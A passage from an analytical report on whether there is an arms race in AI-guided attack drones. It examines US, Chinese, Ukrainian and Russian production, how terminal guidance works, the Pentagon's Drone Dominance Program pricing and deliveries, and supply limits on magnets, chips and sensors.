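Few of the objections were about drones. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated" to pay for major defence purchases through a separate bill. Senate appropriators complained in their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that almost a year after Congress approved an earlier round of one-time money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. They wanted steady annual funding, so that companies would have a reason to build factories.

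The Senate committee's spending priorities still give some indication of how urgent it considers autonomous weapons. Its bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, and $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts for nine kinds of missile, including Patriots and Tomahawks. The committee would probably have divided the money differently if it thought the country was losing a race in cheap drones.

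American officials justify the spending both as a response to rivals and as a lesson from the war in Ukraine. The Senate committee cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Pentagon aimed Replicator at China from the start. When DefenseScoop asked about the 2027 request, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine's low-cost, large-scale use of drones against other drones, and said American forces needed to learn from it.

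### China

China publishes no comparable budget for autonomous weapons, so outsiders have to piece together its programme from procurement notices, state television and company claims. The notices are the best evidence. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Most were for small sums and had deadlines of three to six months, which they took as a sign that the PLA was experimenting. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

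This is weak evidence that China isn't buying AI-guided weapons in bulk. The researchers couldn't see classified orders, and they left most of the requests for autonomous vehicles to a later study. The PLA also published many of the requests to attract companies that had never worked with it, and it might well give a large order to a state manufacturer instead. The requests do show interest in controlling many aircraft at once. One was for a system that could handle more than 80 over distances of more than 200 miles.

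The requests are more useful as evidence of motive. Probasco and colleagues found that they emphasized countering American advantages, particularly by detecting US ships and submarines and interfering with US space systems. This is what one would expect of a state responding to a rival. But much of this evidence concerns sensors and command software, so it is better evidence of a wider military competition than of a race in AI-guided drones.

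According to the South China Morning Post, analysts at the same Georgetown University centre found from other documents that a drone maker in Chengdu had sold the PLA a full combat system and that the PLA had commissioned a leading Beijing university to improve coordination among drones. These contracts show that the PLA is buying the technology, but not how much.

In January 2026, Chinese state television reported a test by the National University of Defense Technology in which it said one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Software divided the tasks among the drones and switched them between scouting, distracting the enemy and attacking, according to *PLA Watch* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026). China Electronics Technology Group, a large state firm, has claimed that one person can control 96 drones. Its engineers said on state television that the drones could finish a mission together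 without any signal, according to *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026). Hosford considers this claim somewhat more credible because civilian Chinese firms have announced similar advances. However, state television has reason to favor tests that go well, and no outside source has reported how either swarm copes with jamming or enemy fire.

Morris and colleagues find it most noteworthy that the PLA has made drone warfare a regular part of its annual training. At the start of 2026, a naval unit practised defending against waves of one-way attack drones flying low over the sea. Such exercises cost less than new weapons and attract less notice, but training for drone warfare every year suggests that the PLA expects to face it.

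The most widely quoted Chinese figure has the weakest evidence behind it. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* reported that the government had ordered almost a million light one-way attack drones for delivery by 2026. Its source was an unnamed representative of the manufacturer, Poly Technologies, who said the firm was turning other customers away. A salesperson might well say this to impress a buyer. The representative didn't disclose the type of drone, so it's unclear whether it was AI-guided. The order may be real, since Ukraine alone receives several times as many drones in a year, but it shouldn't be included in a count of Chinese weapons without these caveats.

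American government assessments describe a Chinese programme that is still developing. The Department of Defense judged in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) that China was still working out the concepts and capabilities for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare and was studying the war in Ukraine for ideas, according to extracts in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. A congressional commission on China reported in November 2026 that the country had displayed an AI-enabled swarm system called Atlas and a large aircraft, Jiutian, that can release small drones and coordinate them. According to a summary by the Syrian news agency SANA (2026), the commission also noted that Chinese researchers see a shortage of varied, real-world data as an obstacle to training uncrewed systems to recognise objects.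 The commission thought that China could learn from how Russian drones have performed in Ukraine.

### How many of the drones are AI-guided?

None of the production figures for Ukraine, Russia or China separate AI-guided drones from the rest. A country could make millions of FPV drones without any AI guidance. But if only one in a hundred of the 7 million drones Ukraine plans to make had terminal guidance, that would be 70,000 AI-guided weapons, far more than Replicator set out to field. Analysts who use drone output to measure the AI arms race could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

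Better reporting would only partly solve this, because the guidance can be sold separately from the drone. Hosford reports that a small Chinese company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertises a vision module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits on a 10-inch FPV drone, and finds it hard to imagine a civilian market for it. An army could buy plain drones from one firm and modules from another and join them in a workshop behind the front, so its drone orders wouldn't show whether the drones would be AI-guided.

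The Pentagon's DAWG also wants software that it can load onto any cheap airframe, according to Defense One. The Pentagon has chosen the company Shield AI to put its Hivemind piloting software on LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed. An army with thousands of LUCAS drones could then turn them into AI-guided weapons with a software update, which an observer counting the aircraft would not detect.

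Some programmes are clearly about AI, but the announcements describe plans more than weapons in service. Britain, for example, has signed an agreement with Ukraine to use battlefield data in developing AI drone swarms. The thousands of Merops interceptors in the Middle East are an exception, but they attack other drones, so they are quite different from the weapon the letter's signatories had in mind.

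Swarm demonstrations can also mislead. Software that keeps 200 drones in formation, or assigns some to scout, doesn't necessarily choose what to attack. The soldier in the Chinese test might have selected every target beforehand, or none. Even a drone that completes its mission after losing its signal may only be flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

Evidence of attacks without human approval is stronger for older weapons such as Harpy than for AI-guided ones. The best-known case that may involve AI is from Libya, where a United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops in 2020. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't establish that they had chosen their own targets in this case or that they had killed anyone. The manufacturer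 has said that an operator has to order each attack. Russell's statement that autonomous weapons are already in use in some conflicts may well be correct, but there isn't enough public evidence to estimate how many such attacks there have been.

### Scharre's case against calling it an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, published in the Texas National Security Review in 2021, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He wrote that scholars usually use the term for rivals whose military spending or forces grow unusually fast because they are competing. Military AI accounted for less than 1 percent of the American defence budget, and he saw no sign of the rapid growth that marked earlier races such as the one between the British and German navies.

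His argument about budgets has held so far, but only because Congress didn't approve what the Pentagon requested. DAWG's $54.6 billion would have been 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion that the administration wanted for defence. The same reconciliation request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Together they would have come to about 6.7 percent. With the Senate committee's figure, DAWG's share would be about 0.4 percent, which shows how much depended on a single bill. These figures don't cover all military AI spending, since other offices also pay for it.

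The share of the defence budget spent on these weapons may have been a better test for an arms race in 2021 than it is now. At an assumed price of $500 each, the 7 million FPV drones that Ukraine plans to make in a year would cost $3.5 billion, about 0.3 percent of the Senate committee's bill. A country with a budget that size could buy as many without changing its total spending much. The letter's signatories worried that the weapons would be too cheap for cost to hold anyone back. Detecting a race in cheap weapons requires looking at how fast orders are growing and what prompted them.

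Scharre's second point was that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a battleship. Countries that adopt it throughout their armed forces, from logistics to maintenance, are not racing to build any particular weapon. This still describes most of the Chinese requests that Probasco and colleagues found. It fits less well for guidance modules for drones that carry explosives, since these modules are parts of weapons and an army can order them by the thousand. There can therefore be an arms race in AI-guided weapons even if "arms race" is the wrong term for other military uses of AI.

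He still saw two risks in the competition, both possible even at low levels of spending. He thought that fear of falling behind could lead armies to field systems before testing them properly, and that faster machines on one side would push the other to take people out of decisions. Later reporting supports the first worry. Defense One describes growing concern in Congress that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, doesn't suit thousands of systems operating at once. Replicator is some evidence against it, because its managers struggled with vetting and delivered late instead of giving soldiers whatever was available.

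### One war's demand, or a rivalry among major powers?

Most drones being made now are for the war between Russia and Ukraine. If those two countries each make 7 million in 2026, the rumoured Chinese order would be only about a fifteenth of the three countries' total, even if it were delivered in full within that year. Replicator's hundreds of drones would be a negligible share.

The United States, though at peace, could outspend the countries at war if Congress agreed, but Congress has not. The Pentagon's request for DAWG was more than 15 times the $3.5 billion that 7 million FPV drones would cost at $500 each. The comparison isn't exact, because the request also covered ships, ground vehicles, training and software. Congress's decision next year may depend more on which party controls the Senate than on what China builds.

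The war also creates demand in countries that aren't fighting it. Whitney cites Ukraine as a reason for American drones, and the Pentagon reports that China is studying the same battles. Some of the apparent race between the United States and China is probably both militaries drawing the same lesson from Ukraine rather than reacting to each other.

Some of the buildup is a response to rivals. The Pentagon created Replicator to counter China before it had a large autonomy budget to defend, and the PLA has asked its suppliers for ways to overcome specific American strengths. Taiwan is a more direct case, because it isn't at war and its only serious military threat is China. In August 2026 its legislature passed a bill to fund drones for its defence, and its defence ministry announced an $847 million contract for 1,554 Altius drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). That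 is about $545,000 each. Taiwan would have little reason to spend so much if China did not claim the island, though it has surely learned from Ukraine as well.

The case for an arms race is therefore strongest between Russia and Ukraine, which are competing mainly to build better weapons, such as interceptors and jet-powered Shaheds. The large number of drones is due more to the demands of the fighting than to this competition.

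The evidence suggests that the United States and China are competing to develop AI-guided weapons but not yet racing to mass-produce them. Both governments are testing swarms, and each makes at least some of its purchases with the other in mind. But the large American order is still mainly a request, and the only evidence for the large Chinese order is one anonymous remark. Reliable figures for either order could quickly change this judgement. A race in software might also be further along than outsiders can tell.

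Europe is harder to classify because its governments are responding to Russia through Ukraine, which is already fighting it. They are paying for Ukraine's drones and developing others with it, and an EU–Ukraine drone alliance began work in September 2026. If the war ended, most of the world's known drone orders would lose their immediate purpose, but the American, Chinese and Taiwanese programmes would not.

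## How are the weapons made in large numbers, and what do they cost?

In September 2026 the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, a Californian company founded in 2023 by competitive drone racers. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Neros won with the Archer AI, which the company says can "fly itself to an operator-selected target" when communications fail. If all 14,000 are this model, the order covers only AI-guided drones, unlike most drone totals. The programme that placed the order also publishes its prices and deliveries.

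### How terminal guidance works

A drone's camera produces a stream of still images, often 30 or more a second. Either the pilot or the software has to pick out the target in those images. In the simplest arrangement, the pilot places a box over a truck on the screen. In a more automated version, a neural network trained on many labelled pictures of vehicles draws the boxes and scores each one by how closely the object resembles the trucks in those pictures. The pilot may then approve a box, or the software may attack whatever scores highest. In the second case the drone is an autonomous weapon, although its hardware may be the same.

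The software then follows the truck from one image to the next. A truck driving at 60 km/h moves about half a metre in a thirtieth of a second, so the software can search a small area around the last position for the patch most similar to its reference picture. It keeps updating that picture because the truck turns and looks larger as the drone gets closer. If a tree hides the truck for a moment, the software can use the truck's earlier movement to estimate where it will reappear.

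The truck's position in the image also gives its direction, and the autopilot turns the drone towards it. A drone that always points at a moving truck ends up chasing it from behind, so better software aims ahead. It keeps the truck at a constant bearing as the drone gets closer, which sailors know as a sign that two ships will collide. All of this runs on a small computer aboard the drone and needs no radio link.

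The software matches patterns of pixels, which explains most of the known ways to fool it. It may mistake an inflatable tank for a real one if the decoy looks right on camera. When two similar trucks pass each other, it can switch to the wrong one. Small errors in the reference picture can build up until the drone is following a patch of road. Fog, smoke and darkness reduce contrast, and a thermal camera helps at night but costs more. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the Pentagon's call for bids in its second round of drone purchases, requires drones that work in all weather and at night. But for the production test, it calls for night vision on only 20 of each company's 120 drones.

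A pilot may also mark a civilian truck by mistake, and the software will follow it just as well as a military one. A pilot who notices the mistake can call off the attack while the link is working, but once jamming has cut the link, terminal guidance lets the attack continue and nobody can stop it.

### Why jamming makes guidance valuable

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands to the drone. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a drone approaching a jammer is most vulnerable at the end of its flight. If the pilot is 10 km from the target and a jammer beside the target transmits with the same power, the drone receives the two signals equally strongly at the halfway point. When the drone is 500 metres from the target, the pilot is 9.5 km behind it, and the noise is about 360 times as strong as the commands. Directional antennas, relay drones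 and rapid changes of frequency help the pilot, but the noise still gets stronger as the drone gets closer. If software takes over for the last kilometre, the pilot needs a working link only for the earlier part of the flight, where the jamming is weaker.

Armies can also avoid jamming without AI. The Shrike 10 Fiber, a Ukrainian design that the British company Skycutter entered in the Pentagon's trials, receives its commands through a fibre-optic cable up to 20 km long that trails behind it. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, another version of the Shrike lets the operator mark a target up to a kilometre away, and a second camera then guides the drone to it even if someone jams the command link.

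The fibre-optic Shrike won the first round of trials with 99.3 points out of 100, and the Neros drone came second with 87.5. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes the gap to the cable's resistance to jamming. This can't be the whole explanation, because the long-distance test took place in a "non-jamming environment", according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. The cable may also have helped by keeping the video clear when the drone flew low.

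A cable adds weight and can snag or break, and each drone still needs its own pilot until impact. Cables therefore reduce the demand for terminal guidance but don't remove it.

### How often do the drones hit?

To measure what guidance adds, researchers would have to fly drones with and without it against similar targets under similar jamming. Combat records alone don't provide this comparison, because commanders may give the guided drones to their best pilots or save them for the places with the worst jamming.

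Manufacturers' claims can also leave out the number of drones launched. The Ukrainian manufacturer General Cherry claims in *New General Cherry’s numbers by Delta are hard* (sUAS News, 2026) that its drones destroyed more than 20,000 targets in June 2026. Delta, a Ukrainian military system, recorded the hits, and the company says it counts only confirmed results. But the hit rate would be about 50 percent if units launched 40,000 of the drones, and about 10 percent if they launched 200,000. The claim also doesn't separate guided drones from unguided ones.

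The Pentagon's trials had better records of how far the drones flew, but not of how many hit their targets. In the first round, only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 km, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The targets at that distance were stationary and nobody was jamming. Officials said that all 11 designs tested at long distance in the second round reached 15 km. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of drones and the second a share of designs. A design might count as reaching 15 km even if several of its drones crashed on the way. The long-range drones in the second round had also already passed a qualifier that required a 10 km flight.

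Terminal guidance can only help drones that reach their final approach. In an invented example, an army launches 100 drones without it, and 40 break down, lose their link early or never find a target. The other 60 reach their final approach and 20 of them hit, so the hit rate is 20 percent of all drones launched. If guidance raises the number of hits to 45, the rate rises to 45 percent. A company that counted only the 60 drones on their final approach would report the same improvement as a rise from 33 to 75 percent. A claimed hit rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says which drones it counted.

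### What makes mass production possible

FPV drones come from a racing hobby, which had created a market for small motors, cameras, radios and flight controllers before armies wanted them in bulk. A company can buy these parts and concentrate on assembly, which people learn quickly. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* describes a course at a Florida air base in which students with no experience build drones from the frame up in the first week. Neros began with 30 drones that its founders built in a basement and delivered to Ukraine by hand, according to TechRadar. It now has a 250,000-square-foot factory in Los Angeles and aims to make a million drones a year by 2028.

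Many companies can compete because it takes so little to start. Forty-nine of them brought 79 designs to the Pentagon's second qualifying round in June 2026. When Napatree, which placed third in the first round, dropped off the list of suppliers, Perennial Autonomy took its slot. An army that buys from many small companies can replace one that fails, but it also has to inspect more products and stock more kinds of spare parts.

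Design cycles are also short. Swarm Defense, an American manufacturer, developed a prototype bomber drone in two and a half weeks for a Pentagon trial in November, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. The Pentagon's call for bids encouraged companies to improve their drones between the qualifier and the main trial that summer. But a prototype isn't a reliable product, and a company that changes its design every few months has less time to find each version's faults.

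Guidance software costs almost nothing to copy, so a company can spread the cost of writing it over a whole order. If writing it costs $10 million, to take an invented figure, that comes to $10,000 per drone on an order of 1,000 and $10 per drone on an order of a million. Each drone still needs a camera and a processor good enough to run the software, and the company has to keep paying engineers to update the software as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

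Guided missiles are harder to make in this way. A Patriot interceptor has to hit another missile at several times the speed of sound, perhaps after years in storage. Its rocket motor, radar seeker and airframe parts have few civilian uses, so its manufacturer can't buy them from a hobby supplier or easily switch suppliers. No startup could replace Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, after a few weeks of trials. This is why the U.S. Army's Patriot contract runs for seven years, whereas the Pentagon plans its small-drone purchases in rounds of about six months.

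The comparison makes drones look a little better than they are, because they do an easier job. A small quadcopter with two kilograms of explosive can't replace a missile that destroys aircraft or reaches a city. Drones may also go out of date sooner, since a radio that works today may be useless once the enemy learns to jam it. A government that buys 200,000 drones in peacetime might need new radios or software for all of them when a war starts.

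### The Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program has $1.1 billion to buy one-way attack drones in four phases, each built around a set of trials called a Gauntlet. The call for bids describes the program as an advance market commitment, which means the government announces how many drones it will buy and at what price, then buys them from the companies that do best. Companies can use the prospect of orders to raise money for factories before they have sold anything.

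In the second phase, companies brought 20 drones each to Michigan in June, at their own expense. Those that did well then had about five weeks to deliver an order of 120 drones as a production test, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Any company that missed the deadline lost its payment and its place in the competition. In August, soldiers flew the drones at Fort Carson in Colorado, looking for targets up to 15 km away, fighting at close quarters and repeating part of each run after dark. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners and give the largest orders to the highest-ranked companies.

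Officials have changed the target price since they announced the programme. Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, gives the original plan. The newer figures come from *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, which the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) published in June 2026. The last two rows of the table are calculated from these figures.

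| | Plan of December 2025 | Plan of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Total drones | about 340,000 over two years | more than 200,000 by 2027 |
| Size of order, first to last | 30,000 to 150,000 | 30,000 to 150,000 |
| Price per drone, first to last | $5,000 to $2,300 | $5,000 to about $3,000 |
| Price cut per doubling of order size | 28% | 20% |
| Budget divided by total drones | about $2,900 | $5,500 |

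The 20 percent comes from comparing the first order with the last. An order of 150,000 is five times as large as one of 30,000, which is about 2.3 doublings. Cutting $5,000 by 20 percent for each doubling gives 5,000 × 0.8^2.3, or roughly $3,000.

This resembles a learning curve, in which the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. But nobody has measured one here, because the Pentagon chose both prices before companies had made the drones, and any two prices will fit some curve. When officials raised the final target from $2,300 to $3,000, the implied price drop per doubling shrank from 28 to 20 percent, which could have happened without any change in the factories. Learning curves also normally use all the units made so far, not the size of each order. The three orders with announced sizes, of 30,000, 60,000 and 150,000, add up to 240,000, which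 is three doublings from the first 30,000. On that basis the price would fall by about 16 percent per doubling, or less once the remaining order is included.

A drone's price may also differ from what it costs to make. A startup with rich investors may sell at a loss to establish itself in the market, and may raise its price later. The drones also change between rounds, so a lower price could reflect simpler parts and a higher one better guidance.

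The $5,500 average can't be what the Pentagon expects to pay for each drone, because it is higher than both the first and the last planned price. At the planned prices, the orders of 30,000 and 60,000 would together cost about $450 million, and the order of 150,000 another $450 million. That leaves about $200 million for the remaining phase. The goal of "more than 200,000" is probably a minimum for an earlier date, since MeriTalk's *Pentagon Maps Major Drone Purchases* reports that the original 340,000 were due by January 2028.

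Prices have not begun to fall. Inside Unmanned Systems reports a cap of $5,500 for each long-range drone in the second phase, up from $5,000 in the first. But officials say the newer drones are cheaper as well as more capable, and some winning bids may have been well below the cap. The original plan expected savings only after the second phase, so the third phase will be the first real test of whether prices fall.

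### Orders and deliveries

Officials said in June that they had ordered 30,000 drones in the first order, but the programme's public tracker showed 20,000 that month, according to Breaking Defense (2026). *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that by 25 August the tracker showed 22,320, of which companies had delivered 13,440, or 60 percent. The Pentagon had wanted all of them within four and a half months, and more than five had passed. Only three of the 11 companies had finished. The Pentagon had not formally accepted any drones from some suppliers, including Skycutter.

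Roblin blames a shortage of parts that the American military can legally use. The law excludes the cheap Chinese components that Ukrainian and Russian manufacturers rely on. The organisers knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to make more parts. Neros, which had specialised in mass production from early on, delivered its 2,400 drones by early July and received a bonus order for 2,000 more.

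In October, the Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow* reported that Skycutter had been the last of the 11 companies to deliver, so the first order seems to have arrived in full by then, though late. Ukraine plans to make about the same number of drones as in that order every 28 hours.

The second order will be harder to fill. If the schedule is the same as in the first phase, the companies must deliver half of the roughly 60,000 drones by early December 2026 and the rest by early February 2027. Neros would have to deliver 7,000 in the first ten or eleven weeks, almost three times its whole original order. On 4 November the Pentagon said that it had sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to American forces in and around the Middle East during the year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone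 Systems to CENTCOM*. The Pentagon didn't say whether these drones came from this programme, and even if all of them did, they would be a small part of the first order.

The programme so far only partly supports the letter's prediction of mass production. Dozens of companies can design a usable attack drone, and several can make thousands. But the United States has struggled to make tens of thousands on time without Chinese parts.

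### What does a drone cost?

The price of a small attack drone depends heavily on what comes with it. The Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 Neros Archers, or roughly $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. GovCon Wire's *Neros Awarded $500M Army IDIQ for Archer Attritable Drones* reports that the Army wants FPV drones for less than $2,000. But the September order for 14,000 Archers was worth over $100 million, or at least $7,100 each, according to the investment research firm Sacra. That order includes explosive payloads as well as a newer model with terminal guidance, so the difference of about $5,000 is not the price of the AI alone. Most of it may be for the explosives and their safety mechanisms.

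The table compares these prices with those of larger weapons. The $500 figure for a basic Ukrainian FPV drone is the assumption used earlier for rough comparisons, not a contract price.

| Weapon | Price each | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Ukrainian FPV drone | $500 | assumption |
| Neros Archer, Marine Corps order | $2,125 | order value divided by number of drones |
| Long-range FPV drone, second US phase | up to $5,500 | price cap |
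| Neros Archer, September order | at least $7,100 | drone with explosive payload |
| Reusable bomber drone | up to $20,000 | cost of production |
| Shahed long-range drone | $20,000 to $80,000 | outside estimates |
| Altius drone for Taiwan | $545,000 | contract value divided by number of drones |

Roblin thinks American companies can build small drones at close to Russian and Ukrainian prices. The Marine Corps order gives this some support, but its price of $2,125 per drone is more than four times the assumed Ukrainian price of $500. With $1 million, an army could buy 2,000 drones at the Ukrainian price, 470 at the Marine Corps price or 140 at the price of the September order.

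A separate guidance module is harder to price than a whole drone, because suppliers often sell the software and camera as part of a package. The module's value to an army is easier to calculate, and depends on the drone and on how much the module improves the hit rate.

Range adds much more to the price. A drone that flies hundreds of kilometres needs an engine or a large battery, a way to navigate and a warhead big enough to justify the trip. The Altius contract may also cover launchers, training and support, so the aircraft alone probably costs less than $545,000. On 25 November the Pentagon announced a potential $500 million competition for low-cost, long-range strike drones, with a demonstration in March 2027, according to Defense Daily's *DIU Adds $500 Million Extended Range Strike Challenge*.

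### Why a cheap drone can be an expensive way to hit a target

The cost of destroying a target is roughly the price of a drone divided by the share of launched drones that succeed. For Russia's Shaheds, it is about ten times the price of the drone. Small drones also cost more per target than their purchase price. If a $5,000 drone reached 10 km only 24 percent of the time, as in the first American trials, an army would spend about $21,000 for each one that got that far, whether or not it hit anything. A target that needs three hits costs three times as much to destroy as one that needs a single hit.

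Terminal guidance can pay for itself by raising the hit rate. In the invented example above, it raised the rate from 20 to 45 percent. Without guidance, a $500 drone costs $2,500 per hit. Adding a $200 module raises the drone's price to $700 but lowers the cost per hit to about $1,560. The module would be worth buying at any price up to $625. On a $5,000 drone the limit would be $6,250, so an army with expensive drones has more reason to pay for good guidance. If the module raised the hit rate only from 20 to 22 percent, the limit on a $500 drone would be $50.

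The calculation leaves out pilots, ground stations and the scout drones that find the targets, which may cost more than the attack drones. Guidance could also cut some of these costs by reducing the need for pilots.

A reusable drone's cost per flight depends on how many flights it survives. The Pentagon has set aside $30 million for up to 1,200 reusable bomber drones, or $25,000 each if it buys them all, far more than it pays for a one-way drone. A $20,000 bomber that survives 40 flights costs $500 a flight, not counting its bombs, but if the enemy shoots it down on its fifth flight, it costs $4,000 a flight.

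## Do they really need no scarce materials?

The shortage of non-Chinese parts that delayed American drone deliveries in 2026 doesn't by itself disprove the signatories' claim about raw materials. Neodymium, a metal in the magnets of drone motors, is more common in the Earth's crust than lead, but few factories outside China can turn it into magnets. New factories could end a shortage of magnets, though not quickly.

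### Magnets

An FPV drone usually has four electric motors. In each one, current runs through coils of copper wire, which push and pull on a ring of magnets that spins with the propeller. Stronger magnets give more thrust for the same weight, so manufacturers use an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. Ferrite magnets, which contain no neodymium, would also work, but the motor would have to be much heavier.

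Neodymium is one of the 17 rare earths. Sanderson (2026) explains in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, that these elements are not rare in nature, but they occur mixed together and separating them can take hundreds of chemical stages. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* that in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 percent. It also made 94 percent of sintered magnets, the strong kind pressed from powder and baked, up from about half in 2005.

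Firsov's upper estimate is that Ukraine will make nine million FPV drones in 2026. At four motors per drone, they need 36 million motors, so each gram of magnet per motor adds 36 tonnes to the total. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* puts the magnets in a small motor at 5 to 15 grams. MP Materials, an American mining and magnet company, assumes 50 grams per drone in *Project Swarm* (2026), or 12.5 grams per motor. That is within CSIS's range, even though the company wants to sell magnets to drone makers and might be expected to guess high.

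Metalnomist's *Global Rare Earth Magnet Production Set to Surge* (2025) projected world output of 310,000 tonnes of magnets in 2025. If China makes 94 percent of that, the rest of the world makes about 18,600 tonnes.

| Magnet per motor | Nine million drones | Share of world output | Share of output outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 g | 180 tonnes | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| 12.5 g | 450 tonnes | 0.15% | 2.4% |
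| 15 g | 540 tonnes | 0.17% | 2.9% |

Adding the 7 million drones that Russia reportedly planned to make would raise the highest share of world output to only about 0.3 percent. Cars use far more. At 4 kilograms per car, the middle of Metalnomist's range for electric and hybrid cars, 540 tonnes would be enough for 135,000 cars, about as many as China built every three or four days in 2025. MP Materials predicts that drones will become one of the largest consumers of high-performance magnets, but at the 50 grams per drone it assumes, 62 million drones a year would use only 1 percent of world output.

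The magnets are also cheap. MarketPublishers' *Global Nd-Fe-B Magnet Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* gives an average price of about $44 per kilogram in 2025, so 50 grams would cost about $2.20. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), another RUSI paper, quotes an expert who thought non-Chinese magnets would cost ten times as much. That would add only about $20 to the cost of a $500 drone, although small magnets cut to a precise shape probably cost more than the average to begin with.

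So the difficulty is getting a factory to take the order, more than the amount or the price. Car companies can promise to buy large volumes years ahead. A drone company wants a few tonnes in an unusual shape and may change the design in six months, which MP Materials says makes it an awkward customer. Tollast reports that European factories expected to make 2,000 tonnes of magnets in 2025, with the first orders going to the car industry. At 12.5 grams for each of four motors, nine million drones would need 450 tonnes, nearly a quarter of that output.

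Drone makers use carbon fibre for frames. If each frame weighs 200 grams, an assumed figure, nine million frames would use 1,800 tonnes, or 1.2 percent of the nearly 150,000 tonnes that CSIS gives for world output in 2025. That is about eight times the share for magnets, but a larger share doesn't by itself make a chokepoint. Japan and the United States are major producers of the raw fibre alongside China, so no single rival could cut everyone else off.

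### Batteries and chips

The raw materials for lithium batteries are also fairly common, but China does most of the refining. CSIS says China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 percent of the graphite for battery anodes. Drones use a tiny share of lithium battery cells. If we again make an assumption, this time that each drone has a 0.15-kilowatt-hour battery, nine million drones would need as much capacity as 22,500 electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries.

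That small share didn't protect Skydio, an American drone maker. Tollast reports that China withheld the company's batteries in December 2024, even though they used the same kind of cells as electric cars. China loses almost no sales by cutting off one drone company.

Chips are made from silicon, one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, but making them requires very specialised factories. An FPV drone carries several on its flight controller, the circuit board that turns the pilot's commands into motor speeds. These are old designs that factories in several countries can make. Tollast describes STM32 processors, made by the European company STMicroelectronics, as widely used in flight controllers. The Chinese firm ArteryTek makes a competing processor. Price is the bigger obstacle to avoiding Chinese parts. A flight controller and speed controller that met American rules cost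 about $180 together in 2025, compared with about $70 for a similar Chinese pair.

Terminal guidance can run on a small single-board computer such as the Raspberry Pi, which hobbyists use for home projects. Tollast says some Russian FPV drones carry the Orange Pi, a cheaper Chinese board, so they can fly despite jamming. The most capable versions use Nvidia chips, but terminal guidance doesn't need anything like the chips in AI data centres. Governments are therefore unlikely to stop a rival from guiding drones by restricting data-centre chips.

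### Thermal cameras and optical fibre

Thermal cameras come closest to needing a truly scarce material. Their lenses often contain germanium, which lets infrared light through. Germanium is rarer than neodymium and seldom forms its own ores, so refiners recover most of it as a by-product, mainly of zinc. China is the dominant producer. It dominates gallium, a metal used in radio amplifiers, even more, with 99 percent of world supply in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S.*

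The camera also needs a sensor to detect the infrared light. An executive at Odd Systems, a Ukrainian camera maker, said that Europe produces about 600,000 of these sensors a year and that Ukraine needs 4 million, according to UA.News' *China’s share of direct drone parts supplies falls to 28%*. Europe's entire output would meet Ukraine's need for less than two months. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Defense Companies Moving To All Domestic Production Of Components* reported in March 2026 that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drone guidance systems, has begun building its own sensor factory.

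A drone that flies only by day can use an ordinary camera, so a shortage of better sensors wouldn't stop production. It would mostly limit how many drones can attack at night. Rationing those sensors would probably also make guidance at night less reliable.

Optical fibre is mostly glass, with a little germanium in the core. If one in ten of the nine million drones trailed 20 kilometres of it, they would use 18 million kilometres. Telecoms companies buy hundreds of millions of kilometres a year, so this would be a few percent of the market, a far larger share than drones take of magnets. According to Tollast, Ukrainian buyers have told reporters that Russians outbid them for Chinese cable after the seller had accepted the Ukrainian offer. This suggests that fibre can run short for whichever side pays less, even without an export ban.

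### Explosives

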